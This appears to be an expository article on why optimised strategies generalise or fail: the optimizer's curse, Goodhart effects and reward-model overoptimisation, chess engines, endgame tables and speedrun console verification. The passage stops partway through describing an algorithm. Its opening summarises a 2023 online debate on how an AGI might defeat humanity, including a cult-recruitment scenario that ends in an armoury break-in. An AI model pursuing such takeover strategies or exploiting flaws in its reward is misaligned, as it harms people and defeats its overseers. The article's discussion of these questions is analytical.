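# Robust and brittle strategies: when optimised plans generalise and when they depend on quirks of one environment

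## What makes a strategy robust or brittle

An optimiser tries many candidate solutions to a problem and keeps the ones that score best. Natural selection works this way, as do chess engines, design software and the training of language models. The solutions an optimiser keeps usually do well by the score that selected them, but they may not do well elsewhere. Engineers call a solution robust if it still works when the hardware, the weather or the opponent changes. A brittle solution relies on an accidental feature of the environment where it was scored, and it fails when that feature is gone. People increasingly receive plans and programs that a machine found by search, and they often have to guess from the outside whether these are robust or brittle.

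### The 2023 dispute

In *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, King (2023) asked what people would see if an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system more capable than humans at nearly everything, tried to defeat them. Many writers expect exotic inventions such as nanorobots because of Vinge's principle, that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do. King thought the history of chess suggested otherwise. The first engines to beat the best human players did so with ugly moves and no new openings, and they valued the pieces roughly as people had since the eighteenth century.

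King also argued that if a route to power made obvious sense, some group of people would already be trying it. So he expected the plans left to find to be ones that people could have tried but never did, because they looked dumb. His example starts with a phone call offering free mayonnaise and ends with the person who answered it, by then a cult member, breaking into a Mexican armoury. A machine-found strategy would support his view if people fully understood it, dismissed it as foolish, and then lost to it.

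The commenters disagreed with him and with one another. One replied that old engines' ugly moves were weaknesses, and that the engines won because no human could out-calculate them. AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays beautiful games, and this commenter thought that superior play tends to be elegant in the limit. If so, experts should find machines' play in a given domain easier to admire as the machines improve.

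Another commenter pointed to speedruns, attempts to finish a video game as fast as possible, which often look insane to ordinary players. Two replies qualified this, noting that early speedruns mostly look like very good ordinary play with a few strange tricks, and that strategies that rely on glitches typically need a great many attempts on a perfect copy of the target system. Strategies that have to work without such a copy might therefore look more elegant. If that is right, taking away the perfect copy should make the strange strategies disappear.

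Another commenter drew on the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths, who argues that people break problems into subgoals because they have little time and computing power. A system without those limits can plan straight through to the end. Its best plan may have no parts small enough for a person to hold in mind, and need not look stupid or beautiful. The commenter gave chess endgame tables as an example. Someone also argued that a capable system would avoid chaotic plans, such as one that works by manipulating a web of unpredictable people, and another commenter asked whether less chaotic plans exist, even in theory.

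Much of the disagreement comes from running together how a plan looks to a person and whether it would survive a change of conditions.

### Terms

A strategy is a rule that determines what to do in each situation. Machine-learning papers call it a policy. A plan is narrower than a strategy because it is a sequence of steps chosen in advance to reach a goal. The environment is everything outside the strategy that determines how well it does, including the scoring and any program that does the scoring automatically, which is called a checker.

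A recipe for a loaf of bread could be "bake for 35 minutes" or "bake until a probe in the middle reads 95 degrees". The timer recipe is open-loop, meaning that it replays fixed actions whatever happens. The probe recipe is closed-loop, meaning that the baker observes and corrects along the way. The baker worked out both recipes in one home oven. That oven, including its thermostat and hot corner, makes up the nominal conditions, which are the exact conditions under which someone found or scored the strategy. A perturbation is any change from them, such as a cooler oven or a wetter dough. If the home oven runs 15 degrees hot, that is a quirk, which is a feature of the nominal conditions that is missing from many of the conditions in which people will use the recipe.

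Write J(s, e) for the performance of strategy s in environment e, and e₀ for the nominal environment. Let E be a stated set of environments. Then

brittleness of s over E = J(s, e₀) − the lowest J(s, e) for any e in E.

Suppose the timer recipe makes a loaf that scores 9 out of 10 at home and 4 in the worst of a set of ovens that run up to 20 degrees hot or cold. Its brittleness over that set is 5. The probe recipe scores 8.5 at home and 8 in the worst oven, so its brittleness is 0.5. The ranking reverses if the set instead contains only the home oven, with probes that may read up to 10 degrees wrong. The timer recipe still scores 9, so its brittleness is 0, while the probe recipe may drop to 3, which gives it a brittleness of 5.5.

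"Robust" is meaningful only relative to a specified E. A strategy is robust over E if it keeps most of its performance across E, and brittle if it loses most of it under small perturbations from E. Brittleness should be read alongside J(s, e₀), because a recipe that burns the food in every oven has a brittleness of zero.

A strategy is elegant if a person can state it as a few principles and follow them. Elegance is separate from robustness, and all four combinations occur. The probe recipe is elegant and robust across ovens. The timer recipe is at least as elegant but much more brittle. A chess endgame table, which stores the result of best play for every position with a few pieces left, is robust across those positions but not elegant, because nobody can reduce it to principles. A recorded list of button presses that finishes a video game through a glitch is usually neither elegant nor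 robust.

An exploit is a strategy that scores well by using a quirk or an error in the environment or the scoring. A commenter in the LessWrong thread observed that when an exploit looks dumb, the system under attack is often the dumb part. His example was a toy whistle from a cereal box that happened to produce a 2,600 hertz tone, which callers used to trick the telephone network into treating a call as free. Exploits are not necessarily brittle. The whistle would work wherever the network responded to that tone, which is a large E, but it would not work on a network that signalled in some other way.

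### Why selection picks up quirks

Ranking candidate strategies by score is enough to select ones that rely heavily on quirks of one environment, even if nothing else in the optimiser favours quirks. A small model shows the size of the effect.

Suppose each candidate's score is V + Q, where V is the part of its performance that holds in every environment and Q is the part that comes from quirks of the test environment and appears nowhere else. Across candidates, V and Q are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, so quirks move scores twice as much as merit does. We then score 1,000 candidates and keep the best.

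Variances add, so the variance of the score is 1² + 2² = 5 and its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ for n draws. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that this number is multiplied by the standard deviation, so the expected winning score is about 3.24 × 2.24 = 7.25.

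For independent normal variables, V's expected share of a given score equals its share of the variance, which is 1/5 here. So the winner has a V of about 1.45, and the other 5.8 points of its score are quirk. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, works through the case in which quality and noise have equal spread. Each measurement is unbiased, so a medical treatment of quality 2 scores 2 on average. But a treatment that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2, because a score that high most likely came from quality and good luck in equal amounts. When noise is three times as spread out as quality, the expected quality is a tenth of the score.

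The winner's performance drops from 7.25 to an average of 1.45 in a fresh environment, where its old quirks no longer affect the score and its new ones average zero. In the worst case over a set E of 16 fresh environments, the most unfavourable quirk lowers performance by about another 3.5 points, so the expected brittleness is about 9.3.

The remedy is to score each candidate in several environments, say 16, and rank by the average. V is the same in every environment, but Q varies independently, so its average has a standard deviation of only 2/√16 = 0.5. The averaged score then has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.12, and the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.6. V now accounts for 1/1.25, or four fifths, of that score, about 2.9.

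| Environments per candidate | Winning score | of which V | of which quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |
| 4 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 16 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 3.34 | 3.14 | 0.20 |

The winning score halves between the first row and the third, but the performance that matters doubles, so anyone comparing the two searches by their winning scores would choose the worse one.

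The second search does better because it tests each candidate in several environments, not because it uses 16 times as many trials. Using the same 16,000 trials to test 16,000 different candidates in a single environment raises the winner's score to about 8.9, but its V is only about 1.8. Even a million candidates in one environment give a V of about 2.2, because testing more candidates there mostly raises the part of the winner's score that comes from quirks.

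All this assumes that the 16 environments have independent quirks. If a quarter of the quirk variance instead comes from something they share, such as a bug in the simulator that generated them all, averaging across the environments does not remove that part. V then falls from 2.9 to about 2.2, and adding more environments from the same simulator cannot raise it above 2.3.

The arithmetic also gives some support to the commenter's claim that glitch strategies need a perfect copy of the target. A search on an imperfect copy will find quirks just as readily, but they will be the copy's quirks, and only V will carry over to the real system. The model doesn't imply that V is elegant, so that part of the commenter's guess needs separate evidence.

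### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer’s curse. As Smith and Winkler (2006) explain in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer’s curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

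The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, though more slowly than the paper first reported. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original, when the true values are one unit apart, and at 0.07 when they are three units apart. The curse therefore mostly disappears when one option is clearly best, but it persists when the top options are nearly equal, as they tend to be at the end of a long search.

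A second measurement in the same environment removes an estimation error, but it doesn't reveal that a strategy depends on a quirk of that environment. The winner in the single-environment search really does perform at 7.25 there, so repeating the test will keep confirming that figure, and only a test in a different environment will expose the problem.

The standard statistical correction is to discount each estimate toward the typical value for options of its kind. Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did an overlapping paper published a year later, whose co-author looks back on both in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In the model above, this means dividing every single-environment score by five. The result is an unbiased forecast, but discounting doesn't change the candidates' ranking, so the optimiser still picks the same winner, with its V of 1.45. Discounting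 changes the choice only when some candidates are more exposed to noise than others. Neyman gives an example with 1,000 precisely measured treatments and 1,000 noisy ones, equally good on the whole. Nearly all the highest raw scores belong to the noisy group, but after discounting, the top ten almost certainly all come from the precise group.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this gap in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. They compared the final score on that set with accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. The final score was too high by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions in the selection set, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Their formula for the overstatement in the best of K candidates' scores is (1 − h²)σκ, where h² is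 the share of the variance that is real, σ is the spread of the scores and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. With the numbers from the model above, the formula gives the same 5.8.

Their results also show a limit of the model. More test conditions help an optimiser choose well only if some of the candidates are good. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 per cent of proposals improved on the instructions they were meant to replace. A larger selection set made the score more reliable in every case, but it led to better final instructions only for sorting questions by type, and not for the other task, school mathematics.

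Systematic errors are a harder problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines a common way of evaluating decision rules. Analysts fit a statistical model to past data, search for the rule that does best according to the model, and then use a model to estimate the gain. A usual safeguard is to split the data and fit separate models for the search and the evaluation. The paper tests the approach on a simulated version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. The simulation was designed so that no rule could beat random assignment, but the standard method still produced estimated gains of around 60 per cent.

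The models in such a study can be accurate on past data and still give misleading predictions. Fitting methods pull predictions toward zero wherever data are scarce, and an optimiser can choose exactly the assignments that this distortion favours. Two models fitted in the same way share the distortion, so splitting the data removes the luck but not the bias, which is much like the simulator bug above. The result does not show that real refugee matching fails. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the original researchers, who then developed estimates that do not depend on such a model to establish the gains.

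### When quirks have heavy tails

When V and Q are normally distributed, extreme values of either are so rare that a very high score most likely comes from a moderately large V together with a moderately large Q. Harder selection therefore always increases V, if only slightly. Glitches may be distributed differently, with most candidates gaining nothing and one gaining enormously.

Suppose that one of the 1,000 candidates has an exploit worth 50 points in the test environment and that no other candidate has any quirk. That candidate wins, but its V is zero on average, the same as a candidate picked at random. Without the exploit, the search would have found a V of 3.24. Averaging over 16 environments cuts the exploit's advantage to about 3.1 points, but the candidate still wins nearly half the time. Ranking candidates by their worst result across the 16 removes the advantage, because the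 exploit adds nothing in the other 15. This is a practical reason for defining brittleness by the worst case in E.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. They take the score to be value plus an independent error, keep only candidates scoring above a threshold t, and ask how the survivors' expected value changes as t rises. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and the tail of the value is sufficiently lighter, the survivors' expected value returns to the average for all candidates, so extreme selection achieves nothing. If the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's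 does, and the value has no upper limit, the survivors' expected value grows without bound.

Value can rise and then fall on the way to that limit. Neyman found this in a model where each study has an unknown amount of noise, usually modest but occasionally huge. Expected quality peaked at 0.57, at a score of about 2.8. A higher score was more likely to mean a very noisy study than a very good treatment, so expected quality fell. An unusually high score from an optimiser is therefore a reason to check the test environment.

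Whether real errors have heavy or light tails is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues looked at two reward models, networks trained to predict how people would rate a language model's answers, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that the errors are independent of the value. Kwa and colleagues doubt it, and a reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post on the same mathematical model, called it implausible. A measure usually tracks its goal well in ordinary conditions but not in all conditions, and an optimiser that searches widely enough will reach conditions where it fails.

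*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides evidence for the reviewer's view. The experiments optimised against reward models while tracking a second, "gold" reward that stood for the true goal. Past a certain point, the gold reward fell as the score rose. If the score were just the true value plus independent normal noise, the gold reward would have kept rising too, only more slowly.

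## Chess engines, endgame tables and shortest solutions

The rules of chess define winning, whereas a reward model's score can differ from what its designers wanted. An optimiser that searches far enough ahead in chess can therefore find moves that guarantee a result against every possible opponent, provided that the game follows exactly the rules used in the search.

### Minimax play

To look ahead, a chess program builds a tree of its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its next moves, and so on. Minimax is a way of choosing a move from such a tree. It values each move by the opponent's most damaging reply and picks the move with the highest value. Written out, the value of a position p is

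v(p) = the highest v(p′) on the program's turn, or the lowest v(p′) on the opponent's turn,

where p′ ranges over the positions one move later. Finished games supply the starting values: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

Suppose move A wins if the opponent misses one difficult reply and loses otherwise, while move B draws whatever the opponent does. The worst result is 0 for A and ½ for B, so minimax picks B. Against someone who misses the reply nine times in ten, A would average 0.9, so minimax gives up an average of 0.4 of a point in exchange for a guaranteed ½ against any opponent. In the earlier notation, let e₀ be a perfect opponent and E the set of all opponents. A minimax-optimal strategy has zero brittleness over E because its score against e₀ is already its lowest.

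If the set E also includes other rules, a move that was safe under the original rules may lose, because changing one rule can change the value of any position in the game tree.

No computer can search chess from the first move to the end of every game. Engines stop at some depth and estimate how good the resulting positions are, so their moves are optimal only if the estimates are right. Picking the highest of many estimates also tends to select positions the engine has overrated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

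### The style of chess engines

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined human chess knowledge with a search over far more positions than a person could consider. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, said that computers have no sense of aesthetics and play whatever move they rate best, however ugly. But some of its moves seemed creative to Kasparov, as Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues note in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*.

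The self-taught program AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions during its search. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal activity, although the network had not been trained on human games. This supports the 2023 commenter's expectation that superior play would become elegant. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, still competes at the highest level. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have also found human-like concepts in Stockfish's network.

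Lomasov and colleagues studied a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained small classifiers to detect six textbook concepts, such as control of the centre, from the network's activity. The best classifiers were about 80 to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. They concluded that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. However, they compared layers of one network rather than weak engines with strong ones. The last layers have to turn a description of the position into a single move, and may discard parts of the description for that reason alone.

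Their network is a good example of a brittle player. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces, its Elo rating drops from 2750, well into the grandmaster range, to nearer amateur level. The pieces move as usual, but the familiar openings are gone. The network plays without looking ahead, so minimax cannot protect it.

None of these studies tests the commenter's claim directly. A direct test would need expert judges to rate moves from engines of different strengths without knowing which engine played them. The evidence makes it hard to argue that superhuman chess has to look ugly, but it does not show that elegance rises steadily with strength.

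### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues asked whether people could learn ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human games. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a vector v. To find one, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position and a worse line from the same search. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity at step t of the better and worse lines, they looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that

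v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The inequality requires the concept to be at least as present throughout the better line as in the worse one, and keeping the sum small keeps v simple. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

They then discarded most of the candidates using two tests. The first was whether a concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. After training on positions that illustrated the concept, this student had to improve more on new ones than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The second test kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

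Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the last stage. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
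|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but with whole-number changes in that pattern, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The gain is still probably real, but less certain than the paper's figure implies.

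The cause of the grandmasters' improvement is harder to establish because, unlike the computer students, they had no comparison group that trained on unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study phase may have helped simply by prompting the players to look for counterintuitive moves, and they call the result a proof of concept.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into attacking it by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. Some moves later it gave up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight worth six together. The sacrifice depends on one small detail, the pawn on h6, which makes Black's king vulnerable and leaves White better off. White would be lost if that pawn hadn't moved. But AlphaZero chooses each move after seeing the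 board, so it can decide against the sacrifice if Black doesn't advance the pawn.

The grandmasters called such ideas "clever" and "very nice", but also "not natural". Part of the strangeness comes from minimax. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, explains that AlphaZero assumes an optimal opponent, does not favour quicker wins and gives material less weight than people do. Human players also try to exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time, so they can prefer a move for reasons that minimax leaves out.

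These concepts are not elegant by the definition used here, because even the researchers could not say exactly what united the examples of the concept behind the bishop puzzle. Experts still seem to have learned something from the examples, so a strategy can be partly learnable before anyone can state its principles.

### Endgame tables

When only a few pieces are left, a computer can calculate the true value of every position instead of estimating it. It does this by working backwards from checkmate, a method called retrograde analysis.

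To build an endgame table for king and queen against king, with White holding the queen, a computer first lists every legal position, about 40,000 before counting whose turn it is. It marks the positions where Black is in checkmate, then those where White can move to one of them, which are mates in one. Next it marks the positions where every Black move leads to a mate in one. It keeps alternating, marking positions where White has at least one move to a marked position and then positions where every Black move leads to one, until it finds no more. White cannot force a win from the remaining positions, and since Black has only a king, they are draws. For captures, the computer looks up the result in a smaller table that it built earlier.

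Endgame tables are built by running minimax backwards from the end of the game, without guesswork. The first complete tables for seven pieces appeared in 2018. They cover about 424 trillion positions and take up 18.4 terabytes. Full tables for eight pieces would cover about 90 times as many positions, and work on them is still under way.

In some positions with king, rook and knight against king and two knights, the table gives a forced mate in 262 moves. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through the moves and thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner. The pieces circle for hundreds of moves without visible progress, yet every move by the stronger side leads to the quickest possible mate. The procedure that built the table also solves king and queen against king, which beginners learn as a short routine. So whether an optimal strategy is elegant depends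 heavily on the problem.

The basic table also leaves out the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw if both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. This endgame has no pawns, so only a capture restarts the count. There are four pieces besides the kings, and the winner needs at least one of them to give mate, so there can be at most three captures. That allows at most four stretches of fifty moves, or 200 moves in all. If the stronger side could force a win within the rule, the table would show a mate in 200 moves or fewer. It shows 262, so the weaker side can always draw with correct defence.

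The result drops from 1 to ½ even though every move was optimal in the game that the computer solved. Players call such a position a cursed win. It is still a win in correspondence chess, where a player may claim a win from a seven-piece table regardless of the fifty-move rule. For over-the-board play, the international chess federation allowed 100 moves for certain endgames in 1984 and 75 for a revised list in 1989, then returned to fifty for all endgames in the early 1990s.

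Under the fifty-move rule, a player who follows the shortest mate can end up with a draw where a longer plan would have won. A computer that includes the rule in its calculation avoids this problem, but its best moves may differ from those calculated without the rule. In queen and pawn against queen, the longest win takes more moves under the rule than without it, because the stronger side sometimes needs a slower route that moves the pawn in time.

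### Shortest solutions and general methods

Griffiths (2020) notes in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that a Rubik's cube can be solved from any position in at most 20 moves, while the methods of the fastest human solvers take around 50. Human solvers memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred move sequences, each for a particular stage such as completing one side, and a short booklet can explain their methods. Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as entries in a gigantic lookup table with little underlying structure. This description is loose, because the cube has about 43 quintillion positions, some 100,000 times as many as the seven-piece chess tables cover, so in practice programs search for a short solution when they need one.

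The difference matters when someone makes a mistake. A list of 20 turns is an open-loop plan, meaning it is followed without checking the cube, so one wrong turn near the start leaves the cube scrambled at the end. A person using the 50-move method looks at the cube between stages and can correct a mistake with a few extra moves. A computer could also recover by searching for a new solution after every turn, but each search takes a lot of computation.

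The difference between general methods and shortest solutions is sharper in Blocksworld, a standard test problem in automated planning. A planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a target arrangement, moving one block at a time. A simple strategy that always works is to put every misplaced block on the table and then build the target stacks from the bottom up. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any solution must move each of them at least once, so the strategy never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves.

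Suppose block A sits on B and C sits on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. The simple strategy puts A and C on the table and then moves each to its target, which takes four moves. The shortest plan takes three moves, putting A on the table, C on B, and then A on D. Each block is in the other's way, so temporarily moving one aside is enough. In a large problem, many such conflicts overlap, and finding the smallest set of blocks to move aside is computationally intractable, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of blocks grows.

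For this reason, Blocksworld has general strategies that solve every instance but no practical general strategy that always finds the shortest plan, as Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) explain in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*. They trained neural networks on several planning problems, and the networks generalised almost as well as strategies from slower, exact methods. They traced some of the remaining failures to the conflict between generality and optimality, and addressed them by changing the costs that training minimised. An optimiser that searches for the shortest plan may therefore miss a strategy that solves every instance.

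### Why people use subgoals

Griffiths, whose argument came up in the 2023 dispute, traces subgoals to people's limited time and computing power. Breaking a task into parts makes each search small and lets people reuse earlier solutions. A system with enough computation could instead choose actions for a small advantage many steps later. Griffiths thinks this explains why some Go programs' play seemed alien to experts, who struggled to identify the goals behind particular moves. Communication is another constraint, because people have to pass on what they know through teaching and language, whereas one machine can copy its results directly to another.

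The 262-move mate fits the prediction that a strategy found with far more computation need not have parts that a person would recognise. But more computation removes only one reason for a strategy to have structure, and Griffiths expects machines to share human traits when they face the same constraints. Large problems impose such constraints on any computer. A six-piece endgame is small enough to solve exhaustively, but the whole of chess is not, so AlphaZero has to rely on patterns that apply across many positions. Many of those patterns match human concepts. Computation matters relative to the size of the problem, so a more powerful machine may produce opaque strategies for small problems while still needing general principles for large ones. The grandmasters' difficulties with AlphaZero's moves suggest that those principles need not be human ones.

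## Recorded button sequences in video games

A tool-assisted speedrun is a recording of button presses that finishes a video game faster than anyone could by hand. It is an open-loop plan, like a memorised list of turns for a Rubik's cube, but far longer. Enthusiasts have spent years replaying these recordings on old consoles, and they have documented in detail which small differences between machines make a plan fail.

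### How players make a recording

The player runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates a console on an ordinary computer. The emulator can advance the game one frame at a time, usually a sixtieth of a second, and the player chooses which buttons to hold on each frame. It can also save the complete state of the imitated console. If a jump goes badly, the player reloads the saved state and tries other presses until the jump succeeds. The finished file contains only the presses that worked.

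One contributor to *Console De-Verified*, a forum thread that the emulator programmer Alyosha started to collect failed replays, wrote that the method requires a deterministic game, in which the same presses always produce the same result, and a way to play presses back. Saved states are optional, but without them the player has to replay the game from the start after every change.

Saved states also make it practical to rely on glitches. Suppose a route contains 20 tricks, each of which works on one attempt in ten. A player would complete all 20 in a single run about once in 10²⁰ tries, but with saved states would need only about ten attempts per trick, or 200 in total. Once a trick has worked in a deterministic emulator, it will work on every replay, however difficult it was to perform. This procedure does not favour a safe route over one that leaves a margin of a single frame.

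TASVideos, a website that publishes these recordings, bans runs that exploit emulator bugs but does not require runs to work on a real console. One user in the thread objected that a run that fails on the console depends on faulty emulation and so isn't fully valid. Others replied that the rule is about exploiting emulator errors, not matching the console's exact timing, and that far more people can replay and study a file that works in an emulator. The emulator is therefore the nominal environment, and replaying a run on a console is a separate test.

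### Replaying recordings on consoles

For that test, a small device plugs into the controller port and supplies the next recorded press whenever the game reads the controller. If the game and the recording get out of step, which players call a desync, the remaining presses arrive at the wrong moments. A run that plays through correctly counts as console-verified.

Alyosha announced the 350th verified run in 2024, when the site had 3,335 current runs, so about one in ten had been verified. The count rose to 365 two months later and then to 400. Bigbass, a site moderator, put the total at 521 by including runs that newer ones had replaced. Alyosha had counted 486 by November 2025.

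Most of the unverified runs may never have been tested, so these figures do not mean that nine runs in ten fail. Testing a run requires the right console and either the original cartridge or a circuit board that behaves like it. Alyosha had to design a board for one game, and then skipped its longest run because he did not want to leave his console on for ten days. But some verified runs needed help, such as having the console's memory prepared in advance. To estimate the success rate, someone would have to test a random sample of runs without changing anything.

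Differences in starting memory are a common cause of failure. When a console is switched on, its memory chips contain unpredictable values, whereas an emulator fills them with a fixed pattern. One run was of a game that seeds its random numbers from these starting values. The player got it to work on a console by loading the right values from a different cartridge before every attempt. In a run of *The Legend of Zelda: Oracle of Seasons*, the hero walks over a pit in the emulator but falls into it on the console. Alyosha traced the difference to incorrect starting values in memory. For some games on the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), Alyosha got promising results by making recordings with memory that started as all zeros instead of the emulator's usual pattern.

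A run of *Wario Land II* failed on the console because the emulator had mishandled an event that depended on a single clock tick. While the character was outside the level's normal boundaries, the game tried to read video memory on the exact tick when the graphics chip released it. Adding a few irrelevant button presses avoided the problem. The sturdier run was therefore very close to the one that failed, but a search that used only the emulator could not distinguish them.

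Despite these failures, most of the recent NES recordings replay correctly. Alyosha wrote at the start of 2024 that failures had become much rarer than successes, provided that the player had used NESHawk, an emulator designed for accuracy. Alyosha also reported that all the site's current runs of the first three *Super Mario Bros.* games worked on a console, including one that lasts 46 minutes, or about 167,000 frames.

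A plan of that length can still be very brittle to small changes in timing, since one missed frame near the start could ruin the rest. But it is robust across consoles that behave like the emulator. The 2023 commenter who said that glitch strategies need a perfect copy of their target was roughly right, and the NES results show that people can sometimes build a good enough copy.

Developers find some emulator errors by studying failed runs. A run of *Batman* kept failing even after Alyosha had rewritten much of the emulator. The cause was a small error in when the processor responds to an interrupt, a signal to stop and handle something else. Correcting it fixed the *Batman* run and a run of a second game. This method stops working when the console itself is unpredictable. The game *Low G Man* reads from memory that its cartridge does not have, and the result is partly electrical noise. Alyosha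 concluded that probably nobody would ever verify a run of it.

### The Super Nintendo's audio clock

Recordings for the next console, the Super Nintendo, fail more often and usually at random. Alyosha suspected the audio chip. The main processor takes its timing from a quartz crystal, but the audio chip has a separate clock based on a ceramic resonator, which is less precise and sensitive to heat.

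In early 2025, the team behind TASBot, a robot that plays tool-assisted speedruns on real consoles, asked SNES owners to run a test program. According to Time Extension's *SNES Consoles Appear To Be "Getting Faster" As They Age* (2025), the 143 responses gave an average audio rate of 32,076 samples per second, against a specified 32,000. Rates on warm consoles ranged from 31,965 to 32,182. Hackaday, an electronics news site, gave a different range with a maximum of 32,349, but the narrower range comes from the team's own statement.

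Temperature explains only a little of the spread. Consoles sped up by an average of 8 samples per second as they warmed up. Felton (2025) reports in *Ancient Nintendo SNES Console Appears To Be Running Faster As It Ages* that even freezing a console changed its rate by only 32 samples per second.

The audio rate affects a recording because games sometimes wait for the audio chip. 404 Media's *Super Nintendo Hardware Is Running Faster as It Ages* gives the example of *Super Metroid*, where the screen fades between rooms while the console loads data, including sound. Emulators generally assume a rate of about 32,040 Hz, and the fastest console in the survey ran about 0.44 per cent faster than that. If four seconds of loading depended entirely on the audio chip, that console would finish loading a frame early, and every later button press in the recording would arrive a frame late.

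Human players can ignore small differences in speed between consoles. Alan Cecil, who runs TASBot, expects that even a fast console would save less than a second over an entire speedrun. A person can wait for a door to open before moving, but a recording moves on a fixed frame whether or not the door has opened. Alyosha found that a test recording of *Ultimate Mortal Kombat 3*, a game with many audio samples, fell out of step within seconds and that the failure was random. If the audio clock is the cause, as he guessed, adjusting a recording to one console's average speed may not be enough, because timing can vary between attempts on the same machine.

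The survey received attention mostly for the idea that consoles speed up with age, which is less certain than the variation between consoles. Hackaday readers pointed out that nobody ran a comparable survey when the consoles were new, so ceramic resonators may always have varied this much. Either way, the variation causes the same problem for recordings.

### The Brute

Researchers faced a similar problem when they used Atari 2600 games to test learning programs. The standard software, the Arcade Learning Environment, runs the games in an emulator. Each game starts in the same state, and in almost all of them the same actions always have the same result. The researchers wanted programs that could respond to what was on the screen, but a program could also score well by memorising one good sequence of actions.

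Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, measured this with an algorithm called the Brute, which some of them had designed to exploit determinism. It stores past games as a branching tree. Each point in the tree is a history h, meaning the complete sequence of actions and screens since the start. For each action a at that point, the Brute keeps an estimate q(h, a) of the best score it can still get:

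q(h, a) = r + the highest q(h′, b) for any next action b,

where r is the number of points the action earns and h′ is the history that results. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so in a deterministic game the estimate never exceeds what the Brute has already achieved from that point. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Start the game and follow the actions with the highest estimates, choosing at random when several are tied.
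2. Occasionally take a random action instead. This becomes less likely at points the Brute has visited often. (The paper's appendix gives two formulas for the probability, 0.05/log(n + 1) and 0.005/log(n + 2), where n is the number of visits.)
3. When the game ends, go back along the path from the last action to the first, updating each estimate.
4. Start again with the new estimates.

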